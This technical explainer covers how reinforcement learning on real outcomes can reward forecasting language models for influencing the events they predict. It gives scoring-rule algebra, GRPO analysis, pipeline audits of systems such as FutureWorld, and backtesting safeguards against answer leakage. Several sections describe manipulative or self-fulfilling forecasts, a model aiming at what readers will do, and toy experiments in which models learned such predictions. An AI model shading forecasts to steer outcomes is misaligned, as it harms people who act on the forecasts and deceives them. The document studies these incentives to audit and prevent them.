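# Keeping forecasting models from being rewarded for influencing the events they predict

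## How models are trained on real outcomes, and how a forecast can change its outcome

A forecasting model is a language model that gives probabilities for future events and learns from how those events turn out. For example, a user might ask whether a central bank will cut interest rates by March, and the model reads the news and answers 70%. When March comes, a program scores that answer against what the bank did, and training software uses the score to adjust the model. This is reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make a model more likely to repeat attempts that score well. It suits forecasting because the outcomes serve as the answers, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

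The method assumes that the event would have gone the same way without the forecast. That assumption is safe when the forecast goes unread, but much less safe when investors, officials or other software act on it before the outcome is known. Part of a good score may then come from the forecast's influence on the event, and training reinforces whatever produced the score.

People now have reason to act on these forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in the forecasting platform Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The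 strongest systems are mostly specialised, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general chatbots are about six months behind them.

### From question to reward

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open and collected news headlines from before that date. The model read the question and headlines, reasoned in writing, and then gave a probability. A program computed the reward from the real outcome and gave the worst possible reward to any answer without a readable probability. The best version, which also used 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven answers per question, had an average error score of 0.190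 on new questions, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.151 for the market's prices.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the first search to the final probability. In that 2025 setup, the research happened before the rollout began. In *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model does the research during the rollout. It writes its own search queries, opens articles and can run code before committing to a probability, and it repeats this at several dates before the event resolves. Training therefore affects both what the model looks up and the probability it reports, and swapping the evidence gathered by trained and untrained models showed that both improved.

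The usual reward is the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower Brier scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, as Levy (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*.

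The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule. That means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, and by no other report. A little algebra shows why. If the event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when q = p. The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty in the event, which is largest when p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. When p = 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.21, while forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 each receive an average penalty of 0.25.

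Other strictly proper rules, such as the logarithmic score, also reward truthful forecasts, but they do not produce identical models. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model under five strictly proper rules and tested each version on 965 held-out questions. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score (0.165, down from 0.186 before training). The log-trained model had the lowest calibration error, meaning that its stated probabilities most closely matched how often events happened. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

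### From reward to update

Most of these pipelines use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to update the model based on rewards. The model produces several rollouts for the same question, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The update makes rollouts with above-average rewards more likely, including their reasoning and searches, and those with below-average rewards less likely.

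Suppose four rollouts answer 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.49, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, with an average of 0.235. Lower scores are better, so their rewards relative to the group average are −0.255, −0.015, +0.075 and +0.195. The update favours the boldest forecast, 0.8, but would have favoured 0.3 if the event had not happened. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of which rollout reasoned well, and truthful forecasts earn the most reward only on average, over many questions. Levy gives the example of a die, where the correct forecast of one in six for a six never receives the maximum reward.

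The original form of GRPO also divides each result by the spread of rewards within the group, but forecasting researchers have tended to drop that step. In 2025 experiments, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, often exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. Ye and colleagues show theoretically that dividing by the spread can shift the probability that training pulls the model toward away from the one set by the scoring rule, while subtracting the average does not. Their proof assumes that all rollouts in a group share one outcome and that, given the evidence, the outcome is independent of what the rollouts reported.

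### Questions that have resolved and questions still open

Whether that independence holds depends largely on when the model answers. A language model's training data stop at a known date, its knowledge cutoff. Developers can therefore ask it about events that came after the cutoff but have already resolved, and grade the answer at once instead of waiting months. This method is called backtesting, and all the experiments described above except some of Levy's used it. The outcome is settled before the rollout starts, so nothing in the rollout can change it. However, the developer must keep later information from the model, which rules out unrestricted internet access.

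Live training uses forecasts that the model makes before the event resolves. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, stores each evening's forecasts and fills in the rewards the next day. The answer can't leak into the forecast because there is no answer yet. But anybody who sees the forecast can respond to it while the outcome is still open.

The literature mostly sets aside the possibility that a forecast can change its outcome. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes real-world outcomes as independent of the model. This is a fair description of the paper's own offline training, and the paper states that it did not evaluate feedback loops from deployment.

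### What publication does to the incentive

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. A high forecast makes the run more likely, so a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees an honest report.

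The simplest version has the event's probability rise in a straight line with the published forecast:

p(q) = a + bq.

Here a is the probability if the published forecast is zero, and b measures influence. At b = 0.2, raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the event's real probability by two. Putting this into the Brier formula gives an expected loss of

q²(1 − 2b) + q(b − 2a) + a.

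A self-consistent forecast is still correct after people have read it and reacted. It satisfies q = a + bq, so q = a/(1 − b). The table compares it with the forecast that scores best. The values of a and b are invented to illustrate the incentive and are not estimates of how much influence any real forecast has.

| Influence | Published forecast | Event's probability after publication | Expected Brier loss |
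|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0.2 | 0.625 (self-consistent) | 0.625 | 0.2344 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.2 | 0.667 (best-scoring) | 0.633 | 0.2333 |
| a = 0.7, b = 0.2 | 0.875 (self-consistent) | 0.875 | 0.1094 |
| a = 0.7, b = 0.2 | 1 (best-scoring) | 0.9 | 0.1000 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.8 | 0.5 (self-consistent) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.8 | 0 or 1 (best-scoring) | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.10 |

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, a forecast of about 0.667 gets the best expected score, although the event then has a probability of 0.633. Overstating the probability adds a small error, but it also moves the event's probability a little further from 0.5, which makes the outcome easier to predict. In the earlier formula, the overstatement raises (q − p)² slightly but lowers p(1 − p) by more, and the forecaster could not change p(1 − p) without influence over the event.

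With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the problem is worse because the only self-consistent forecast, 0.5, gets the worst expected score. Announcing 0 makes the event 10% likely, and announcing 1 makes it 90% likely. Either forecast has an expected penalty of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecast of 0.5. The score therefore gives the model no reason to prefer a 10% chance of the event to a 90% chance, even if the event is a bank run and the difference matters to everyone else.

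A negative b describes a warning that prompts people to prevent what it warns of. The incentive to influence the event remains in this case. Near a self-consistent forecast p\*, a small increase in q changes the expected loss at the rate b(1 − 2p\*). Whether b is positive or negative, moving q in the direction that lowers the loss also makes the outcome more certain. The rate is zero only if b is zero or p\* is exactly one half.

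How easily training could pick this up depends on the size of the gain over honesty relative to the noise in the scores. In the case with a = 0.5, the gain is about 0.001 per question, while the standard deviation of a single question's score due to luck is about 0.16. It takes roughly 24,000 questions for the noise in the average to shrink to the size of the gain. In the case with a = 0.1, the gain is 0.15 and the noise is at most 0.3, so four questions are enough. By this arithmetic, a few questions with strong influence are a greater risk than faint influence spread over every question, although a large enough pipeline could learn from both.

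The general result does not depend on the influence being a straight line. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are forms of influence under which the best-scoring forecast differs from the self-consistent one, and that under fairly mild assumptions the two almost never coincide. For yes/no questions, they can construct a rule that keeps the error as small as desired, but the stakes then vary enormously between one part of the probability scale and another. For three or more outcomes, no rule can keep the error that small. They also simulated straight-line influence under the Brier score. For yes/no questions, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the event's real probability can reach half of b when influence is weak, as it does in the table at a = 0.7. These proofs and toy simulations establish what a perfect score-maximiser would report,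 but a language model partway through training does not maximise its score perfectly.

### An effect, a reward for the effect, and an aim

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a forecast moved the market, that the model is learning to move markets, and that the model is trying to move markets. Any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

Whether a forecast affects its outcome (whether b is nonzero) depends on its readers, not on how the model was trained. A developer could train a model by backtesting alone and then put it on a public website, where its forecasts might influence events every day even though no training update rewarded the model for that influence.

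Training rewards a forecast's influence when the forecast gets a more favorable update because it changed the event. Live training on published forecasts can do this, but whether it does depends largely on how the model is updated. Suppose a developer repeatedly publishes forecasts, waits for the outcomes, and fits the model to them, treating the outcomes as fixed in each round. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, a first forecast of 0.5 produces a probability of 0.6, which becomes the next forecast. The forecasts then move to 0.62 and 0.624, converging on 0.625, where the forecast equals the probability it produces, rather than on 0.667, which has the best expected score. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, forecasts starting at 0.3 move to 0.34, then 0.372, and eventually to 0.5, even though 0.5 has the worst expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, several procedures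 that hold the outcome fixed while improving the forecast converge in this way.

GRPO has some of the same protection. Suppose a pipeline publishes one rollout from a group of eight, and publication turns a No into a Yes. All eight are then scored against that Yes. Rollouts that gave nearly the same probability gain or lose together, and subtracting the group average removes the shared gain or loss. A smaller advantage remains, and it grows with the distance between the published forecast and the rest of the group. This follows from the algebra, but confirming that it holds in a real pipeline would take an experiment.

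This protection is lost when the comparison is across different outcomes. Some methods replace the group average with a baseline that a second model learns to predict, as Turtel and colleagues did in their most accurate 2025 runs. Their questions had already resolved, so the forecasts could not affect the answers. If forecasts were published before the questions resolved, the same method would give a rollout full credit for its influence, because the baseline does not change with the outcome. Choosing between models by hand can also reward influence. Suppose a developer publishes forecasts from two checkpoints (saved copies of the model at different points in training) on separate sets of questions and keeps the one with the better live record. If the questions are influenceable, meaning that their answers could change because a forecast became known, a checkpoint that leans toward 0 and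 1 has an advantage that does not come from better foresight.

A model aims at the effect if it chooses its forecast partly for what readers will do with it. A model can be rewarded for influence without aiming at it. For example, it could pick up a habit of rounding 0.875 up to 1 on widely read questions without reasoning about readers at all, and the score would still reward the habit. A model could also come to seek influence without that reward, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen with no gradient running through the outcome. Direct evidence is limited. Hudson reports experiments in a toy environment where models had learned to make manipulative predictions and a different training objective removed the behaviour. The experiments show that the behaviour can be learned in principle, but they are little evidence of how often language models acquire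 it.

An auditor needs different evidence for each of the three claims. A price jump after publication suggests that the forecast had an effect, and a reasoning trace that includes predictions of how readers will respond suggests that the model aimed for one. To determine whether training rewards the effect, the auditor needs to check which forecasts were released before resolution, who could act on them, and whether the scores used for each update or choice of checkpoint came from the outcomes those forecasts predicted or from different ones.

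## Listing the routes from a forecast to its outcome

Before adding any safeguard, an auditor should draw the whole pipeline and look for every path by which a forecast could affect its own score. Some paths run through people and websites that the developers may not think of as part of training. For example, a reader acts on the forecast and changes the event, a web page records the result, and the training software reads that page to score the forecast.

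### Drawing the pipeline

A causal influence diagram is one way to draw the routes from a forecast to its outcome. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws a system's decisions as squares and its rewards as diamonds. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what information the system has when it decides. The paper's diagram of ordinary supervised learning has no arrow from the system's answer to the correct label, but its diagram of an online stock predictor does. If investors trust the system, a forecast that a company will be worthless in a week may bankrupt the company and so earn full reward.

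*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that a system making a single decision can have an incentive to control something only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. Removing any arrow in the chain removes the incentive along that path. A complete chain shows only that an incentive is possible. For any such chain, the proof in *Agent Incentives* (2021) constructs an example in which each variable copies the one before it, so the decision fully determines the reward. In real systems, the influence along a chain is usually much weaker, and the diagram does not show how strong it is.

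To apply the rule to a forecasting model, treat the whole rollout as the decision, including its searches. The main chain is then:

model → rollout → forecast → readers → event → resolution source → score → next model

The resolution source is the page, dataset or official used to determine the outcome. The auditor then adds arrows that skip part of the chain. A forecast could change the recorded result without changing the event, for instance if an official reads the forecast before ruling on an ambiguous case. The score could also guide someone choosing which model to keep.

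Arrows can also lead back to the training data. In the simulated market of *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026), each new forecast changes how much investors want to buy at each price, their demand sets the prices, and the price history becomes the next training sample. The simulation ran this loop for twelve updates. It doesn't show how strongly forecasts move real markets, but a pipeline that includes questions about prices, or uses prices as evidence, needs the same loop in its diagram.

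### FutureWorld as a worked case

Han and colleagues' live training system, FutureWorld, is a useful example because they describe its daily cycle in detail. It collects candidate events from 72 websites and turns them into yes/no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be between 84 and 85°F. About 2,047 questions a day remain after filtering, and the system keeps 500 of them, balancing the subjects and avoiding near-duplicates.

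At 20:00 the system collects the day's questions, and the model makes four rollouts for each. In every rollout the model has live Google search and must use it at least once before answering. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the answers, scores the stored rollouts with the negative Brier score and updates the model with GRPO. A forecast therefore has roughly a day to affect its outcome. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no retrievable answer on time, and the system discards these without trying again. At that rate, about 322 questions and 1,290 rollouts count towards each day's update.

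A language model applies three filters to the candidate questions, keeping those that public evidence can settle, that concern a meaningful real-world outcome, and that are safe for public release, meaning free of sensitive or harmful content. None of the filters tests whether a forecast could change the answer. The requirement for a meaningful outcome might even favour questions whose answers forecasts can influence, since people have more reason to act on forecasts about things that matter to them. This is a guess from the filter's wording, and Han and colleagues report nothing that would test it.

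The paper does not state whether anyone released the training forecasts before the questions resolved, or who had access to the stored ones. The phrase "safe for public release" refers to the questions, not the forecasts. The three trained models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so few people seem likely to have acted on their forecasts. But an auditor shouldn't have to rely on that assumption, and access logs would show who had seen the forecasts.

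| Arrow to check | How influence could travel | What is known for FutureWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast → event | A reader or trading program acts on the probability | The paper is silent on who could see forecasts |
| Research → event | Someone notices or responds to the model's searches | Possible in principle, since every rollout searches the live web |
| Forecast → resolution source | Whoever records the result changes the entry or its timing | Outside websites supply the answers; access to forecasts is unknown |
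| Forecast → later evidence | A forecast moves a market price that later rollouts read | Searches can return prediction-market pages; access to forecasts is unknown |
| Recorded result → update | The score reinforces the rollout that made the forecast | Present by design |
| Recorded result → choice of model | Developers keep the checkpoint with the better record | The paper compares nine checkpoints on the same 500 questions |

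The arrow to the resolution source includes the timing of the answer, because FutureWorld drops questions that are answered late. As an invented example, suppose each event has an even chance of happening, and the source posts 80% of Yes answers on time but only 50% of No answers. Then 40% of all questions are scored as Yes and 25% as No, so the best-scoring forecast is about 0.615 (0.40/0.65) instead of 0.5. This biases the data even if no forecast influences anything. If a forecast could also hurry or delay the announcement, it could change the training data without affecting the event.

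Han and colleagues let the model read prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi during its research, and leave the effects to future work. Reading a price does not influence the event, but if traders have seen the model's earlier forecasts, the price may partly reflect them, and the model could mistake its own earlier forecasts for independent evidence.

A different kind of reward can remove an arrow. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) discusses rubric rewards, which grade the model's research against explicit criteria. Echo, a live forecasting system from UniPat AI, trains on such rewards. If the score ignores what happened, the forecast can't affect the reward by influencing the event. The auditor still needs to know how the developers chose the rubrics. If they kept the ones associated with accurate published forecasts, outcomes affect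 training again. Han and colleagues also point out that rubrics reward research that looks good, even if the forecast is inaccurate.

### The standard to audit against

After drawing the arrows, the auditor needs a rule for which ones training may contain. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, called consequence-invariant training, as part of a design for a "Scientist AI", a model that estimates probabilities without having goals of its own. Its core requirement is that the training objective, the rule for updating the model and the rule for selecting checkpoints must not favour or penalise a model because of the consequences of releasing its answers.

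This forbids rewarding a model for the consequences of its forecasts, whether they occur or someone only predicts or hopes for them. It also forbids choosing among checkpoints by the accuracy of their published forecasts, even if the training reward doesn't depend on those consequences.

The model may still learn to predict consequences. A developer can train it to answer "If we publish a forecast of 80%, how likely is the bank run?" and penalise wrong answers. The developer can't reward it for giving the forecast that leads to the outcome someone prefers or the one that is easiest to predict. Software outside the model may also use its predictions to decide what to publish, as long as the criteria are explicit and open to audit.

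The requirement also limits how a developer may use outcomes that arrive after publication. Bengio and colleagues fix the dataset for each training run and assume that the run's own released predictions cannot have caused anything in it. Later observations may enter a larger dataset for a later run. In the example with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, publishing 0.667 gives the event a probability of 0.633. If the developer uses the outcome to reward the model for that forecast, the model gains from having made the event more predictable. If the developer instead adds the outcome to the next run's dataset as a historical fact, every candidate model in that run is scored on the same event and none can alter it. The best answer in that run, given that the developer had published 0.667, is 0.633. A model that shaped future training data would get no reward for it in its own run.

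The end of a run is harder to define in a pipeline that updates every day. FutureWorld starts each day from the previous day's model, so if each day counted as a new run, the restriction would have little effect. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their argument suggests checking which rollout receives the score. FutureWorld stores a rollout, waits for the outcome and then reinforces that rollout. If its forecast was public, the update can reward it for what the forecast caused. The alternative is to wait for the event and then ask the updated model the question again, showing it only what was known before the event, including the published forecast. The new rollouts are then scored on an outcome that none of them affected.

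So FutureWorld's training does not reward the effects of publication if nobody could act on its forecasts before they resolved. Either way, it falls well short of the full Scientist AI design, which trains on a fixed dataset that separates established facts from people's claims and does not start from a pretrained language model.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, based on swapping possible futures that the model's starting assumptions treat as equally likely. Training meets the definition if such a swap changes nothing in it except the corresponding labels. In one of their examples, a number moves one step left or right each turn, and the published probability of a step to the right becomes the true probability, as long as it lies between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range comes true, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another. A model whose training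 meets the definition must treat left and right as mirror images around zero, so it can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides. It could still steer towards zero, because that pattern is its own mirror image.

The formal definition is difficult to use in an audit because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to certify from a model's behaviour. They also leave its exact relationship to the core requirement for future work. They offer proofs and informal arguments, but no experiments on a trained system. In practice, the auditor has to inspect the code that computes the reward, the origin of each outcome and the records of how the developers chose checkpoints.

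### What group comparison does to the incentive

The group comparison in that code's GRPO step removes the gain from influence that all the rollouts share. The derivation below shows how much of the gain remains. It is original algebra, and no experiment has tested it on a forecasting model.

Suppose K rollouts give forecasts q₁, …, q_K for one question, and the developer publishes their mean, m. The event then has probability p = a + bm. Let Y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Since Y² = Y, rollout k receives the reward

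r_k = −(q_k − Y)² = −q_k² + (2q_k − 1)Y.

Write s for the average of the squared forecasts. The group's average reward is −s + (2m − 1)Y, and subtracting it leaves the relative reward

A_k = −(q_k² − s) + 2(q_k − m)Y.

A small increase in q_k raises the mean by 1/K as much and the event's probability by b/K as much. Through this influence alone, the rollout's expected raw reward changes at the rate (b/K)(2q_k − 1). Its expected relative reward changes at the rate

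2(b/K)(q_k − m).

The two rates differ by (b/K)(2m − 1), which is the same for every rollout. This difference is the shared gain from making the event more certain, and the group comparison cancels it. The table shows this for four invented forecasts with b = 0.2 and a mean of 0.9.

| Forecast | Gain from influence, raw reward | Shared part | Gain from influence, relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
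| 0.85 | 0.035 | 0.040 | −0.005 |
| 0.90 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.005 |

The remaining gain pushes forecasts slightly away from the group's mean, but the ordinary incentive for accuracy works against it. With p held fixed, the relative reward changes at the rate 2(1 − 1/K)(p − q_k). For these four rollouts, this rate is 1.5 times the gap between the event's probability and the forecast, while the influence term is 0.1 times the gap between the forecast and the mean. If all the rollouts agree, the influence term is zero and only the incentive for accuracy remains. Training can then settle only at the self-consistent forecast, which is 0.625 when a = 0.5 and b = 0.2.

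If the published forecast is the mean of four rollouts and the baseline ignores the rest of the group, training would settle at about 0.633 in this example, compared with 0.667 for a single forecast published directly. Publishing an average reduces each rollout's influence even without a group comparison.

A general theorem in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same answer. The paper proves that when rewards depend on the other responses in the group, GRPO's expected update counts a response's own reward minus 1/(K − 1) times its effect on the total reward of the others. Substituting the Brier rewards gives 2(b/K)(q_k − μ), up to a constant factor, where μ is the model's average forecast. Gao and colleagues treat the subtraction as a defect because it penalises responses for helping the rest of the group, but here it removes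 the shared gain. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice prompts, and all 12 runs for which they had an exact prediction ended very close to it. Those runs rewarded varied answers, so they support the theorem but not its use in forecasting.

The cancellation also assumes that the software leaves out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) also shows that this division can cause overconfidence by itself, so an auditor who sees forecasts drifting towards 0 and 1 should check for the division before blaming influence. Han and colleagues do not say whether FutureWorld's version of GRPO includes it.

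Group comparison gives much less protection when a single rollout can change the event. Suppose seven rollouts forecast 0.3, and an eighth forecasts 0.95 and takes an action that changes the outcome from No to Yes. The change raises the eighth rollout's raw reward by 0.90. Its relative reward rises by more, 2(0.95 − 0.381) or about 1.14, because the change also lowers the other seven rollouts' rewards, so the comparison increases the reward for influence. Publishing a group's mean cannot produce this case, but a search query or another action during research might. FutureWorld's updates reinforce the model's search queries along with its final probability.

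## Training on questions that have already resolved

The simplest safeguard is backtesting. A forecast made after an event cannot change it, so training cannot reward the model for influencing the event.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes several remedies for self-fulfilling prophecies that, like backtesting, use predictions only where they cannot affect whether they come true. It contrasts these with the more ambitious goal of a model that ignores its own influence even when it has some, and says it is unclear whether realistic training would produce one. Backtesting doesn't need such a model, because a prediction can't affect an event that has already happened, however capable the model is and whatever it is trying to do.

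### Building a backtest

The developer starts by choosing a base model and estimating its knowledge cutoff. The official cutoff is only a rough guide. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. Its answers showed no knowledge of the meeting until they told it that its cutoff was November, and then it gave the correct date. The date may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, which is a strict upper limit if the weights don't change afterwards.

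In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues followed the stricter rule. Their base model came out on 28 July 2025, and their training forecasts start on 1 August. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) were less strict with their training data. They built their model, OpenForecaster, from Qwen3, which came out in April 2025 and has no official cutoff. They trained it on questions that resolved between January 2024 and that release, so the base model may have already seen some of the answers. Training could therefore reward memory over forecasting, but it could not reward influence, because the events were already over.

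Prediction markets supply a limited number of ready-made questions, so developers also generate others from news. Chandak and colleagues had one language model write up to three questions per article and another check them, pick the best and remove wording that gave away the answer. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues instead generated each question using only news from before a chosen date, then had a separate model look up what happened.

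The developer then excludes evidence published after a cutoff date, usually set some time before the answer became known. Chandak and colleagues used no articles from the last month before a question resolved. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of resolved Polymarket questions and dated news, sets the cutoff two days before each market closed, because reports from the closing day may already reveal the result and time zones make the boundary between days unclear. If the model searches during its rollouts, the search tool has to enforce the same cutoff.

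Finally, a program scores the forecast against the stored answer. The answer needs to be fixed before the first rollout, or a forecast could still affect the record of an event it can no longer change. In *Future-as-Label*, the model that determines outcomes never sees the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise but the forecaster can't influence them. OpenForecaster's free-text questions are less well protected, because a small language model reads the forecaster's answer and decides whether it matches the correct one. A manual check found at least 95% of its decisions accurate, but training could in principle favour vague answers that the grader accepts too easily. An auditor should treat this as a remaining way for a forecast to influence its recorded result.

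### What the main pipelines gained

Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines Lab, March 2026) describes a backtest in which the forecasting company trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would happen by a given date. Before training, research agents gathered material on each question, and Mantic stored it as a fixed prompt. The model read the prompt and described when the event was likely to happen, and software converted this into the probability that it would happen by the deadline.

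Training raised the model's score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose model in the comparison. On this scale, answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering with the previous tournament's share of Yes outcomes, 18.8%, would score 22.3. Without the prepared research and the tools for describing a distribution, training added only 3 points, and the model's score stayed below that of the untrained version that had them.

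The gain is harder to interpret because the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. The model had not seen the test questions, but it may have learned from training what happened during and after that quarter. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 experiments by making every test forecast later than the last training outcome.

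| Pipeline | Base model | Training questions | Result on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | Brier score 0.215 to 0.190; OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | Brier score 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 Metaculus questions |
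| Mantic | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated | Baseline score 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better) |
| Chandak and colleagues, OpenForecaster | Qwen3-8B | 52,183 generated from news and 2,000 from Metaculus | Better Brier-based score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 free-text questions |
| Ye and colleagues, *AlphaBet* | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 Polymarket events | Brier score 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 to 2 |

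The rows show that models with 8 billion to more than 100 billion parameters can improve without training on open questions. The pipelines can't be ranked from these results because the rows use different questions and sometimes different scales.

Backtesting can also fail. Levy trained small models on resolved questions and let them read old versions of Wikipedia articles, but the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributes this to the noise in single outcomes, but added in an October 2026 note that the experiments used GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, which weakens the results. The failure is therefore poor evidence against backtesting in general.

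The main practical advantage is speed. Turtel and colleagues' 2025 runs took about three days on eight graphics processors, and the largest used about 110,000 questions. FutureWorld, the live system described earlier, gets about 322 usable answers a day, so it would need roughly 340 days to collect as many. It would also be limited to questions that resolve within a day, whereas those in *Future-as-Label* cover events up to several weeks ahead. A developer using past questions can also replay the same events with a different reward or algorithm and compare the results, which is impossible with live questions once they have resolved.

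### How the answer gets into the evidence

The drawback of using settled events is that the answer already exists and may reach the model. Many developers have relied on search engines' date filters to prevent this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested those filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, setting them to return only pages from before each question opened.

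| Share of questions with at least one page that… | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| gave strong evidence from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| stated the answer directly | 41% | 55% |

A language model made these judgements, and its grades exactly matched those of human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 134 pages. Most mismatches were between neighbouring grades.

Some leaks came from pages that kept their original date while their contents changed. For a question about North Korean missile tests, the search returned a tracking page first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Another result was a 2016 article that leaked only through its list of related stories, which mentioned a launch in December 2023. The date stated on a page could also be false, as with one marked as last updated in 2020 that described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Missing information could also reveal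 an answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war suggested that the answer to a question about war by 2024 was no.

Removing pages with later facts doesn't fully solve the problem, because today's search engine still ranks the old pages that remain. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the city's virology institute featured prominently. The high ranking of such pages can hint at later events even if the pages themselves contain no later information.

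Leaks can greatly improve apparent accuracy. El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with strongly leaking pages. They had chosen questions for which at least one page stated the answer, so the average effect across all questions would probably be smaller.

Leaked answers in training questions can make a forecaster worse. More than 40% of the questions selected by Chandak and colleagues' pipeline contained the answer in their own text. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer instead of reasoning about the event. Training it instead on 30,000 questions without these leaks improved its forecasts, and training it on 10,000 fully filtered questions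 improved them more. Such leaks don't reward the model for influencing events, but a developer who gets poor forecasters from backtesting may switch to live training, where that reward is possible.

The best protection is a news collection saved at the time. Forecast-Dojo and OpenForecaster both use the monthly snapshots in Common Crawl's news archive. Some article dates are still unreliable. Of Forecast-Dojo's 18.8 million articles, 13.1% had only the date of the crawler's visit, and another 28.3% were dated by when they were modified. Ye and colleagues therefore also had a language model check the 15 most relevant articles for each event, and dropped the event if the model found a leak.

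Filtering live search results can work fairly well, too. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 137 of 10,000 search results (1.37%) still leaked after filtering. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks among 1,000 results that the automated check had passed. That sample is consistent with leaks in up to about 0.3% of the passed results, which would put the true leakage rate at up to about 1.7%.

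Even a low leak rate per search result can affect many rollouts. If a model reads 20 results and each has an independent 1.37% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.9863²⁰, or about 24%. Leaks probably cluster around certain questions, so the real share of affected rollouts is likely lower, but an auditor should still measure leakage per rollout as well as per result.

Removing later information from search results doesn't prevent leakage if the model already remembers the answer. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) addresses both problems by splitting a forecast's explanation into separate claims and checking when each could first have been known. If a claim could only have been known after the forecast date, the system rewrites the forecast using only evidence that passed the check. In tests on 2,769 yes/no forecasts, neither search nor claim checking alone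 achieved both low leakage and good accuracy. The tests did not include training a model on the rewritten forecasts.

### Questions that only hindsight would produce

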